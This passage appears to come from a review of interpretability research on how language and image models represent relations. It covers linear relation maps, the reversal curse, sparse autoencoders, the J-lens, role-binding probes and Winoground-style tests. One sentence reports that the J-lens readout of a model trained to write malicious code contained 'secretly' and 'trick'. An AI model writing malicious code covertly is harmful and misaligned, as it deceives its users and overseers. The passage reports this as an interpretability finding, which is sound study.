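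Changing the constant changes which question the formula answers, so this is more than a list of features. It still captures less than one might expect of a relation, because any answer that fits both the subject and the general type will satisfy it. Such a method would have trouble picking out a man's father in a family with several generations of fathers, because his grandfather and his son could also be fathers closely associated with him. In OLMo-3-7B, the model Rohweder and colleagues studied, the linear map matched the model's answer 87.5 per cent of the time for capitals but only 7.5 per cent for fathers, though the huge number of possible names could also explain that gap.

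Rohweder and colleagues can predict how well a linear map will work for a relation from a prompt that doesn't mention the relation. They put each subject into the prompt "... is known for" and used a variant of the J-lens to rank words by how strongly the subject's vector promoted them. If the answer to a relation ranked highly, the linear map for that relation usually worked well. Across 28 relations the rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures put the relations in the same order. In the six other models it was between 0.43 and 0.69. For comparison, counting how often the subject and object occur in the same training documents gave a correlation of 0.46. These results fit the theory in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) that a subject's vector contains the answers to many relations added together, and that later layers select one of them.

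The effect of wording is another reason to doubt that the maps are stored relations. A relation shouldn't depend on how it is phrased, but Rohweder and colleagues cite *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) for the finding that linearity varies with phrasing, as well as with the model and the layer.

The best evidence that some maps encode relations comes from arithmetic. Christ and colleagues trained a small network to produce a map from the vector for a relation's name, such as "plus 6" or "minus 3", and then had it produce maps for arithmetic relations it hadn't trained on. These maps gave the right answer 96 per cent of the time on average. A map that extracted one property of 13 couldn't do this, because 13 has to lead to 19 under "plus 6" and 10 under "minus 3". With ordinary relations, the network succeeded only when a new relation was so similar to one it had trained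 on that their maps were interchangeable.

### The reversal curse

A linear map goes from subject to object. Researchers can calculate its inverse, but a model that can get from the subject to the object can't necessarily do the reverse.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested this with invented celebrities, so that the facts couldn't have been in the models' original training data. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", using 30 facts with 30 paraphrases of each. For a second group of celebrities, the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers then asked new questions about the first two groups.

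| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers reversed the first kind of sentence, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Larger models, more data and different training settings didn't help.

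They found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it answered that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't say who her son is. This result is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about private individuals. But Llama models without such training showed the same difference.

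The result matters for identity because, by Frege's test, an identity statement can be reversed, unlike an ordinary predication. Each of Berglund and colleagues' descriptions was meant to fit exactly one person. If Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. A model that had stored this as an identity should be able to give the description from the name and the name from the description. GPT-3 acquired something closer to a tendency to produce the description after the name.

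Yet Berglund and colleagues report that models such as GPT-4 easily reverse "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt. The model then has both A and B in its activations, so attention can go from the description back to the name, as in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' reflexive route from "pie" to "Ann". Training, by contrast, adjusts the model's weights to make B more likely after A. When B later appears without A, the model has no A to attend to, and nothing in training has made B lead to A. The reversal curse therefore shows that language models don't apply the symmetry of identity to what they learn in training, not that they lack the rule.

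### Causes and remedies

One cause is that the models are trained to predict each word from the words before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. After training on facts stated in one order, GLM answered about 80 per cent of the reversed questions correctly, while Llama answered none. A fine-tuning method called BICO raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

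In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They argue that more text alone won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will still appear in only one order.

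Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, object that such remedies avoid the problem by making the task easier. They trained standard transformers on artificial facts, using a single vector for each person and relation instead of a name made of words. The models saw both directions of each fact for some people and only one direction for the rest. On the missing directions, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means always ranking the right person first. Transformers can therefore learn to reverse relations, and Wang and Sun blame the failure on how models turn names into representations of people.

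The first of two proposed faults is that a model represents Daphne Barrington in its lower layers when it reads her name, but in its upper layers when it is about to produce her name. If the model doesn't connect the two representations, it can't treat the person in "A is B" as the person it needs for "B is A".

The second is that similar names interfere with each other during learning. Let *α* and *β* be the activations that two names produce in the layer that forms the vectors for the two people. If *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ are the gradients, which show how each person's vector should change, then one training step on both people changes the first vector by

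−*η*(‖*α*‖² *g*ₐ + (*α* · *β*) *g*ᵦ),

where *η* sets the size of the step. The second term is unwanted, since it comes from facts about the other person. If *α* is (1, 1, 0) and *β* is (0, 1, 1), then ‖*α*‖² is 2 and *α* · *β* is 1, so the other person's gradient has half as much weight as the right one. If the names had no activations in common, the second term would disappear.

Wang and Sun then built a model that predicts the vector for the next concept instead of the next word. It learned to reverse facts stated with names, but it did worse with more layers and when more people shared a first or last name, as one would expect if names interfere. Wang and Sun also had to specify where in the network the vectors for people would be.

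They call the curse a binding problem, but it differs from tying pie to Ann. The model has to bind its representation of a person as a subject to its representation of the same person as an object, which is close to recognising that Hesperus and Phosphorus are one planet. The experiments show that a model can learn reversal when each person has a single vector, but they don't show that split representations are the main cause of the curse in large language models, where the one-way training task may also contribute.

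Berglund and colleagues' figures are from 2023, so they don't show how often current models make these mistakes, though Wang and Sun still described the curse as a failure of current models in 2025. Asking a newer model about Mary Lee Pfeiffer would be a poor test, because the example is now well known and the model may have seen it in both orders. A model that writes out its reasoning could also get round the problem by listing famous actors, recalling each one's mother, and finding the match in its own text. It would then answer correctly even if its weights still stored the fact in only one direction.

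### A dog is an animal

Every dog is an animal, but many animals aren't dogs, so a network that represents class inclusion has to treat the two classes differently.

Vectors can naturally represent one category as included in another. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for being an animal and the second for being a dog, so that *dog* is (1, 1, 0) and *cat* is (1, 0, 1). A probe that reads the first number will classify both as animals, while a probe that reads the second will pick out only the dog. Anything classified as a dog is therefore also classified as an animal, but not the reverse. The same pattern would appear if every dog in the training pictures were on a lead. The lead feature would then be active whenever the dog feature was, even though a dog isn't a kind of lead.

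Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, looked for hierarchies among the features that six types of sparse autoencoder extract from image models. For most of the types, they used 500,000 images to find pairs in which one feature was usually active when the other was, and treated the first as the more general one. They then tested these hierarchies on another 500,000 images.

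The features formed sensible groups, but nearly all the hierarchies had only about two levels, such as birds and kinds of bird. In one type of autoencoder, about a third of the features in the hierarchy were at the third level or below. Another type had a hierarchy built into its design, but the features meant to be more specific were often more general than the features above them, or had no clear meaning.

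The general feature also often failed to respond as it should. Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe each activation with few features, which causes a problem for class inclusion. In the example above, describing a dog as "animal" (1, 0, 0) plus "what is special to dogs" (0, 1, 0) takes two features. A single feature (1, 1, 0) gives the same result, so the autoencoder can use one fewer feature by leaving "animal" inactive whenever there is a dog. Researchers call this absorption. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both features are active but the general one tends to get weaker as the specific one gets stronger. So when the "animal" feature is inactive, the image model may still represent the dog as an animal, through the feature for dogs.

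Some of the groups aren't classes. Grandien and colleagues deliberately count a tennis racket as a more specific aspect of tennis, although a racket isn't a kind of tennis. In one hierarchy, angels came under birds, probably because of their wings. In another, a feature for "pool" covered both swimming pools and billiard tables, which don't look alike but share a word in the captions that the image model, CLIP, learned from. The feature for chickens had roosters, hens and eggs below it. A rooster is a kind of chicken and an egg isn't, but how often the features are active together doesn't distinguish the two relations.

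## What sparse features and word-list readouts show of relations

A probe can detect only what a researcher trains it to detect. Sparse autoencoders and the J-lens instead turn an activation vector into a list of features or words, without the researcher choosing in advance what to look for. Such lists are already poor at separating the rooster, which is a kind of chicken, from the egg, which isn't. Whether they can show who bit whom depends on how each tool makes its list.

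### How a sparse autoencoder makes its list

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which gives a strength to every feature in a large dictionary, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the activation vector from those strengths. For an activation *x*, it calculates

*z* = *S*(max(0, *Ex* + *c*))

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₙdₙ*.

*zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction, while *E*, *c* and *b* are numbers that stay fixed after training. *S* limits how many features are active, for example by setting all but the strongest to zero. In Koromilas and colleagues' experiments, the dictionary has 16,384 features, and 64 of them can be active at a token. Training brings *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. Researchers then use the texts that activate each feature to work out what it stands for.

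A sparse autoencoder's decoder only adds feature directions together, and each feature contributes the same direction whatever else is active. This suits a model that stores concepts as directions and adds them up. But suppose the direction for *star* is (1, 0, 0), the direction for *coffee* is (0, 1, 0), and the model's vector at the word "Starbucks" is (1, 1, 2). No combination of the two features can produce the 2, so the autoencoder must either leave it out or use another dictionary entry for Starbucks, with nothing in that entry to connect it with stars or coffee.

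### Multiplying features

PolySAE, the tool that Koromilas and colleagues built, keeps the encoder and changes the decoder to

*x̂* = *b* + *Az* + *λ*₂*B*(*z* ⊗ *z*) + *λ*₃*Γ*(*z* ⊗ *z* ⊗ *z*).

The term *Az* is the ordinary sum. The quadratic term multiplies the strengths of every pair of features, much as Smolensky multiplied roles by fillers, and gives each pair its own direction. The cubic term does the same for groups of three. If the pair *star* and *coffee* has the direction (0, 0, 2), the decoder can produce (1, 1, 2) without a separate entry for Starbucks. A dictionary of this size has about 134 million pairs, so the researchers build all the pairs' directions from a small shared set. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, this makes the autoencoder only about 3 per cent larger.

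Many of the interactions make sense. A feature for surgery interacts with one for transgender people in a text about "gender reassignment surgery", and a feature for DNA interacts with one for "mod" in "genetically-modified". Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the interaction in each of 70,000 pairs matched a concept combining the two features, and about 12 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.9.

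To test whether the quadratic term only records which features occur together, the researchers compared the strength of each pair's interaction with how often both features were active at the same token. The correlation was 0.06. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the covariance of two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with the same count.

The contrast is limited evidence. Covariance measures how two features vary together, so it was almost bound to correlate with the co-occurrence count. The interaction strengths come from the decoder's weights alone, and random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The low correlation rules out the explanation that the interactions merely reflect how often features occur together, but it doesn't show what they do represent.

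In a steering experiment, the researchers added the directions of two PolySAE features to GPT-2's activations and checked whether a word for the compound became more likely. With the features for Canada and oil, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while directions from an ordinary autoencoder gave "Trans Mountain". The target word moved up the ranking in 230 of 324 tests. Because the researchers added only the sum of the two directions, the result isn't evidence about the products. It does show that PolySAE learns better single features, perhaps because the products describe the compounds and the single features no longer have to.

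These interactions don't appear to be relations, because in the formula *z*₁*z*₂ equals *z*₂*z*₁. If the features for *dog*, *man* and *bite* have the same strengths in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", every product is the same, and so is the rebuilt vector. Unless the strengths differ, the decoder also can't distinguish a compound from a coincidence. It adds the Starbucks direction whenever *star* and *coffee* are active together, whatever connects them. PolySAE finds compounds, in which two concepts narrow each other or make a new one. To represent a relation, one of the features would already have to include a role, as *dog-as-agent* does, and an ordinary autoencoder can have features like that too.

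### Whether a phrase keeps the features of its words

Attributing a property to a thing is simpler than relating two things. If features add up, the features of "yellow shovel" should be those of "shovel" plus those of "yellow", since a shovel is no less a shovel for being yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel." They recorded which features were active at the noun and calculated

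lost share = (features active without the adjective but not with it) / (features active without it).

If "shovel" activates ten features and six of them stay active when an adjective is added, the lost share is 0.4. This share was typically between 0.2 and 0.6 and grew as the researchers added more adjectives. In artificial data, where the researchers had made each vector by adding known features, a large enough autoencoder did produce the expected union of features, so the method can find features that add up when they are present.

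Absorption, in which a specific feature switches off a general one, could explain some of the loss, but autoencoders designed to reduce absorption showed much the same pattern. The loss may also reflect where the researchers looked more than how the model works. In the middle layers, roughly 60 per cent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually at the noun itself, so the model may have used them already. At the layer where they disappeared, most had fallen to about zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. If the adjective had suppressed them, we would expect more strongly negative values.

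These results count against reading the active features as a description to which each new word adds an item. But they don't show that the changes encode yellow as a property of the object, because the sentence has only one object that "yellow" could describe. A better test would compare "a yellow shovel and a red bucket" with "a red shovel and a yellow bucket", since the features would have to differ between the two to encode which color belongs to which object.

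### Whether the effects of features add up

A feature can also matter because of how the rest of the model uses it. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 strongest features at one point in a model, removed hundreds of random subsets, and measured how the model's output changed. They then tested how much of this variation they could predict by giving each feature a fixed effect and adding the effects.

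The researchers tested three models on six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For most of these behaviours, the effects of single features accounted for nearly all of the combined effect. Adding up the single effects put subsets of features in almost the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and including effects for pairs raised this to 0.996. Pairs helped in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. They helped far more when the researchers added features to a model to steer its answers to exam questions, raising the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

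Two features can interact in this way without the model representing a relation between them. Suppose that either feature is enough to make a model answer "Paris", so the output is 1 if at least one is present and 0 if both are removed. Across the four possible subsets of the features, the best additive formula leaves a third of the variation unexplained, and adding a term for the pair explains the rest. The interaction arises because each feature is a backup for the other.

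Additive effects also don't show that a model lacks relations. Ma and colleagues left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild. If the information about who did what is in that part, it stays in place in every run and doesn't affect the measurements.

### New combinations of concepts

A list of features should also work for combinations of concepts that were absent from the data used to make it. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this on artificial data for which they knew the true concepts. In the simplest case, which has three concepts, the training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third, while the test data pairs the first with the third. Because the first concept always appeared with the second in training, a tool could learn to detect one by looking for the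 other, and would then fail the test.

Sparse autoencoders failed on the new combinations, and more training data didn't help. To find out why, the researchers kept the autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best short list of features for each activation. This made little difference. With the true dictionary, the same search reached an accuracy of about 0.97, even with 10,000 concepts. The main fault was therefore in the directions the autoencoder had learned.

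Linear probes also had trouble. With up to 500 concepts, the search scored 0.92 on new combinations using a dictionary it had learned, while a probe scored 0.83. With more concepts, the search too learned a bad dictionary and scored lower than the probe.

The difficulty arises partly because a model can store more concepts than its vectors have numbers. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once. In theory, a search can recover them from a vector of about 920 numbers, but a linear readout needs about 20,000. Many models use vectors of around 4,000 numbers. Any tool that only adds up weighted entries can therefore miss a concept that is present as a direction.

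Their tests on real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, used familiar kinds of text and so didn't include new combinations. All the methods did about equally well on these tests. The artificial concepts also have no roles and are only present or absent to some degree. An autoencoder has to recognise *dog* when it first appears with *man* before it can help show who bit whom, so the new-filler test is demanding for tools as well as for models.

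### Features made to stand for relations

If an autoencoder doesn't find a feature for a relation, researchers can train it to have one. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 in *AlignSAE*, after training the model further on invented biographies of 1,000 people. Their questions about these people covered six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. An ordinary autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features.

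The researchers then added one reserved feature, or slot, for each relation. A second round of training rewarded the autoencoder when the right slot was the most active, and penalised it when other features carried the same information. After this training, in the sixth layer, the right slot was the most active for every test question, and for 91 per cent of questions with wordings not used in training, such as "alma mater" for "university".

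Changing the slot also changed the answer. Asked for someone's date of birth, the model answered with a date, but when the researchers strengthened the slot for *university*, it answered "Wesleyan University". At the most effective strength, the model correctly answered the substituted question 84.7 per cent of the time in the paper's detailed results, although the abstract gives 94.8 per cent.

About three quarters of the failed changes at that strength produced an answer of the right kind for the wrong person. At a higher strength, one person's major came out as geography instead of physical therapy. The slot seems to set the kind of answer, while the person comes from the rest of the activation, so a slot for *university* doesn't contain the fact that a particular person went to a particular university. The constants in Rohweder and colleagues' linear maps acted similarly, turning a question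 about the largest city into one about the capital.

Relations can also be chained, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The mentor of Barbara's classmate may be someone else, so a list of *mentor* and *classmate* doesn't distinguish the two questions. With 20 relations, Yang and colleagues trained the model to name the mentor first and then the mentor's classmate, and trained the slots to match each step. The slot for *mentor* was always active at the first name and the slot for *classmate* at the second. But the slots at either step contain only one relation, so the questions are distinguished by the order of the two names.

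Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training produced the neat match between slots and relations, and that GPT-2 itself may not organise relations this way. The slots show that the model's activations contain enough information to identify a relation and that researchers can use this information to change an answer, but not that the model has a separate component for each relation.

### A list of words the model might say

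Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates an activation into the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. It needs neither a dictionary of features nor labels.

The calculation uses a derivative, as Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps do, but averages it over a thousand varied texts where they used examples of a single relation. A small change to the activation *h* at one layer and token changes the last layer's activations at that token and all later ones. The lens is the average of these effects:

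*J* = average of (change in *h*_last / change in *h*).

Multiplying an activation by *J* gives an estimate of its effect on the last layer, and the model's own final step turns that into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*U* · norm(*Jh*)),

where *U* is the grid of numbers that the model normally uses to choose its next token, and norm rescales the vector. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

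Averaging matters because a derivative from a single text mixes a general tendency to say a word with the use of that word in the text. Suppose the score for "dog" changes with an activation at a slope of 3 in one text and −1 in another. The average slope of 1 shows that the activation tends to make the model say "dog", but not when or why. Gurnee and colleagues want to measure this general tendency, but averaging is also a reason to expect trouble with roles, since a word's role depends on its use in a particular sentence.

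Each word in the vocabulary has a direction, called its J-lens vector. J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these vectors with positive weights. Only a few are allowed because there are more words than numbers in an activation, so adding enough vectors might produce any activation. According to Dawlah and colleagues, J-space accounts for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a model's activations.

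When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, it output only the numbers, but the J-lens readout included "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". On code containing a mistake, the readout showed that the model had noticed the bug. In a model trained to write malicious code, the readout contained "secretly" and "trick". A model with its J-space suppressed still writes fluently but has difficulty with complex reasoning, so J-space contributes to that reasoning.

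The lens has directions only for single-token words, although the researchers describe extensions to phrases. Its word lists also leave out roles, so a list can contain "victim", "attacker", "dog" and "man" without showing whether the dog or the man is the victim. Dawlah and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open whether the concepts in J-space have roles.

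### Testing J-space for roles

Dawlah and colleagues studied that question in three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last was trained to follow instructions. Their 2,400 sentences used three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. In each group of four sentences, each person was the agent twice and the patient twice, and was named first once and second once in each role. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by always choosing the first noun.

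The researchers tested the full residual stream, J-space, the stream with J-space removed, and a random set of 16 directions. They included the random set because they had limited J-space to 16 words per sentence, and a probe generally does worse with less information. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Whole stream | Stream without J-space | 16 random directions | J-space alone |
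|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.643 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.589 | 0.573 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.590 | 0.574 |

Removing J-space had almost no effect on the probe's performance, and a probe given only J-space did slightly worse than one given random directions. More flexible probes, which can multiply entries, didn't eliminate the gap. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the 16 words could change from sentence to sentence while the random directions stayed the same, which may make J-space harder for a probe to read.

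The strongest words in J-space included "sentence", "noun", "verb" and "Passive", along with meaningless fragments. The test sentences resembled grammar exercises, and the models apparently processed them that way. J-space might contain different words in a long conversation about a real doctor and nurse, so a test on bare sentences may underestimate it.

The high figures in the first two columns come from probes trained on the same pairs of people they were tested on, and at the end of the sentence such probes failed on new pairs. At the person's own name, a probe on the full stream did somewhat better than chance on new pairs, with an accuracy of 0.594 to 0.644, while a probe on J-space scored 0.510 to 0.524. But a probe on 16 random directions scored 0.575 to 0.713, and in Qwen it easily beat the full stream. With only two pairs to learn from, a probe on thousands of numbers may fit details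 specific to those pairs, and the test is too small to show much about how general the code is.

Dawlah and colleagues repeated some tests with a variant called the R-lens, by Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda, and found similar results. They describe it in one place as a different way of calculating the derivative and in another as a lens for relations. The first description fits the title of the work that introduced it, "Making j-lens more faithful on early layers". The R-lens also produces a list of words.

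### Steering the answer without changing the roles

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. They measured the result by asking "Who treated someone?" and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. In one group of four sentences, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer" was as follows.

| Sentence | Score for "doctor" over "lawyer" |
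|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | −2.38 |

The score is positive whenever the doctor is the agent, in either word order. It averages 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 10.25. An edit that added 1 to all four scores would make the model more likely to answer "doctor", but it would not change the gap between treating and being treated. An edit that makes the doctor the agent should have a large effect where the doctor was the patient and little effect where the doctor was already the agent, so the gap would shrink.

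The edits changed the answers in Gemma-3-12B. Pushing the activation one way raised the score by 0.94, pushing it the other way lowered it by 0.99, and a random push did nothing. But in all three models, the edits affected the gap no more than pushing along a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence, such as a chef. In Qwen, the pushes also failed to steer the answers in the intended directions.

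This result deserves little weight, for two reasons. First, the researchers looked for a direction that raised one person's score over the other's, averaged over sentences in which that person was the agent and sentences in which they were the patient, so it probably raises the score for "doctor" whatever the doctor is doing. Second, they also tried a direction based on the difference between agents and patients, but at the end of the sentence it varied too much between samples to be usable.

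The second reason is that a check on the editing method failed. Swapping the J-lens components for "doctor" and "nurse" should have made the model more likely to give the other name. Dawlah and colleagues required the probability to change by at least 0.05, but the largest change was 0.0048. They accept that the edits may have been too weak to affect the roles.

Removing J-space gave a clearer result in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. The researchers deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's name, then compared the damage on questions about roles and questions about which person fitted a professional description. Accuracy on roles fell from 0.990 to 0.740, while accuracy on professions was still 0.920. The share of the model's confidence margin lost was 27.5 percentage points larger for roles than for professions. The other versions of the lens gave similar results, and deleting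 random directions made almost no difference. Deleting J-space at the end of the sentence did no harm.

Qwen showed hardly any such damage. Gemma-3-12B did, falling from 0.883 to 0.736, but the researchers set this result aside because the two kinds of question weren't equally hard for that model and random deletions hurt it too. They count one positive result in three, and Gemma-3-12B may be a second. The Gemma-3-27B-IT result is also a reason to be cautious about probes. J-space in that model contains something the model needs to assign roles, even though a probe could read the roles from it barely better than by guessing.

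### When the list contains no relation

Someone who reads only the J-lens list will probably miss the difference between a nurse treating a doctor and a doctor treating a nurse, but this does not show that the model fails to represent that difference.

The models' answers show that they keep track of the roles. Before any editing, Gemma-3-27B-IT named the right agent 99 per cent of the time, Gemma-3-12B 88 per cent and Qwen 79 per cent. A network that had lost the roles couldn't do better than 50 per cent. So the models hold the roles in a part of the activations, or in a form, that the list of words leaves out.

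A relation's absence from the list would be better evidence that the network lacks it if the tool had found relations in a network known to contain them. McCoy and colleagues checked their formula this way, on networks they had built with and without systematic binding. One could test a sparse autoencoder or a J-lens similarly by building a network that stores *dog* ⊗ *agent* + *man* ⊗ *patient*, applying the tool, and seeing whether its list changes when the dog and the man trade places.

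## Relations in models that process images

Image models are the closest modern case to Rousseau's being that only senses, which sees two sticks but has no words for them. A language model receives sentences in which the writer has already stated the relation, usually with a verb and grammar that shows who did what. An image model receives a photograph of a dog biting a man as a grid of brightness values, and has to work out which patches belong to the dog, which belong to the man, and how the two are related. For some years, test results seemed to support Rousseau's argument.

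### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a single vector *v*, another turns a caption into a single vector *t*, and the product *v* · *t* measures how well they match. In training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures and captions and has to pair them up. For picture *i*, training reduces

−log( exp(*vᵢ* · *tᵢ* / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*vᵢ* · *tⱼ* / *τ*) ),

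where the sum covers every caption in the batch and *τ* sets how much small differences in score matter. The result is close to zero when the picture matches its own caption much better than any other. The same calculation, with pictures and captions exchanged, trains CLIP to find the right picture for each caption. Researchers call this contrastive training.

Suppose the batch contains images of a horse eating grass, a plane above a city and a child with a kite. A model can pick the right caption for the horse image using only features for *horse* and *grass*. "The grass is eating the horse" has the same features, but people hardly ever write such captions, so training almost never penalises a model for accepting one.

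In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in the captions of two standard photograph collections, or cut the photographs into pieces and rearranged them. Most models still matched pictures with captions almost as well as before. So a model can do well at this matching task, which CLIP is trained on, without representing relations.

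### Swapped captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests models on examples where knowing which concepts are present does not help. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four pairings of picture and caption. It passes the caption test if the right caption beats the wrong one for both pictures, and the picture test if the right picture beats the wrong one for both captions. A model that guesses passes each test a quarter of the time. To pass both, it must give the two correct pairings the two highest scores, which happens by chance one time in six.

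| | Caption test (%) | Picture test (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |

We should expect scores below chance from a model that mostly ignores word order. If such a model rates one of the two pictures higher, it does so for both captions, so it matches one caption to the wrong picture and fails.

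CLIP passed the caption test on 81 per cent of the 26 examples in which the swap changes what the words mean, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present", slightly more than people did. It passed on only 23 per cent of the examples that swap relation words, such as verbs and prepositions. A watch and the act of watching are different concepts, so a model can tell those captions apart just by listing the concepts in each. With so few examples the 81 per cent figure is rough, but it fits the view that CLIP was matching concepts.

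Models fail some Winoground examples for reasons other than relations. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis which found that 19.5 per cent of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent have unusual wording.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' own test is larger and simpler. In nearly 24,000 cases, a model has to choose between two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing is right half the time. CLIP scored 56 per cent on spatial relations and 61 per cent on verbs. Another model, BLIP, scored 66 and 56 per cent. When the captions differed in which property went with which object, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door", BLIP scored 88 per cent and CLIP 62 per cent.

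FLAVA scored 25 per cent on relations. A model that ignored word order would score about 50, so FLAVA must have responded to the order in some way that had little to do with the picture. High scores on this test are also hard to interpret, because someone who hasn't seen the picture can guess that horses eat grass and not the reverse.

When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included scrambled captions and very similar pictures, it improved considerably on relations and properties. This suggests that the earlier training did too little to reward learning them. The failure may also lie in how CLIP compares a picture with a caption. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that the weakness appears when CLIP matches pictures with captions, but not within either kind of input alone.

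### What newer models get right

In most current models that answer questions about pictures, an image encoder turns the picture into a vector for each patch, and a language model then processes these vectors alongside the words of the question, rather than comparing two finished vectors. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked five such models about everyday photographs, for example whether a dog was to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

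Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the five, scored 98.6 per cent, and the older Qwen2-VL-7B scored 96.1 per cent. Two smaller models, Qwen2-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B, scored 60 and 53 per cent. Knowing what dogs and newspapers are like doesn't help a model tell which is on the left, so the best models must get the answer from the picture. The poor results of 2022 therefore no longer hold for simple spatial relations. These questions don't show whether the models can also tell who is biting whom.

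Some of the remaining mistakes happen after the model has identified the relation. When Cui and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step, its score fell from 53 to 46 per cent. Its reasoning often described the layout correctly, but its final answer assigned the relation to the wrong object.

### Binding by place

To describe a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a model has to track which colour belongs to which shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (*Visual symbolic mechanisms*, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B does this with an index for each object's place in the picture. The index serves the same purpose as Feng and Steinhardt's tags in text.

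In one experiment, researchers gave the model an image of a blue triangle and a green square, and the caption "This is an image with a blue triangle and a" to complete. They ran the model again on an image in which the two objects had swapped positions, and copied the output of individual attention heads from that run into the original one. If a head carries the missing object's features, the answer should stay "green", because the caption omits the green square in both runs. If it carries the object's position, the answer should change to "blue", because the square in the second image is where the triangle was in the first. Heads in about layers 18 to 21 pushed the answer towards "blue", while heads in later layers carried the features.

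The model therefore seems to find the place first and then look up what is there. To test the second step, Assouel and colleagues showed the model pictures of four objects and asked for the colour of one, identified by its shape. They then exchanged the places recorded in two objects' attention keys, as Feng and Steinhardt had exchanged tags. If the question was about the square, an attention head looking for the square's place should now find the circle and return its colour. In the layers with the look-up heads, the colour the model gave changed as predicted in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. The exchange worked much less well in earlier layers.

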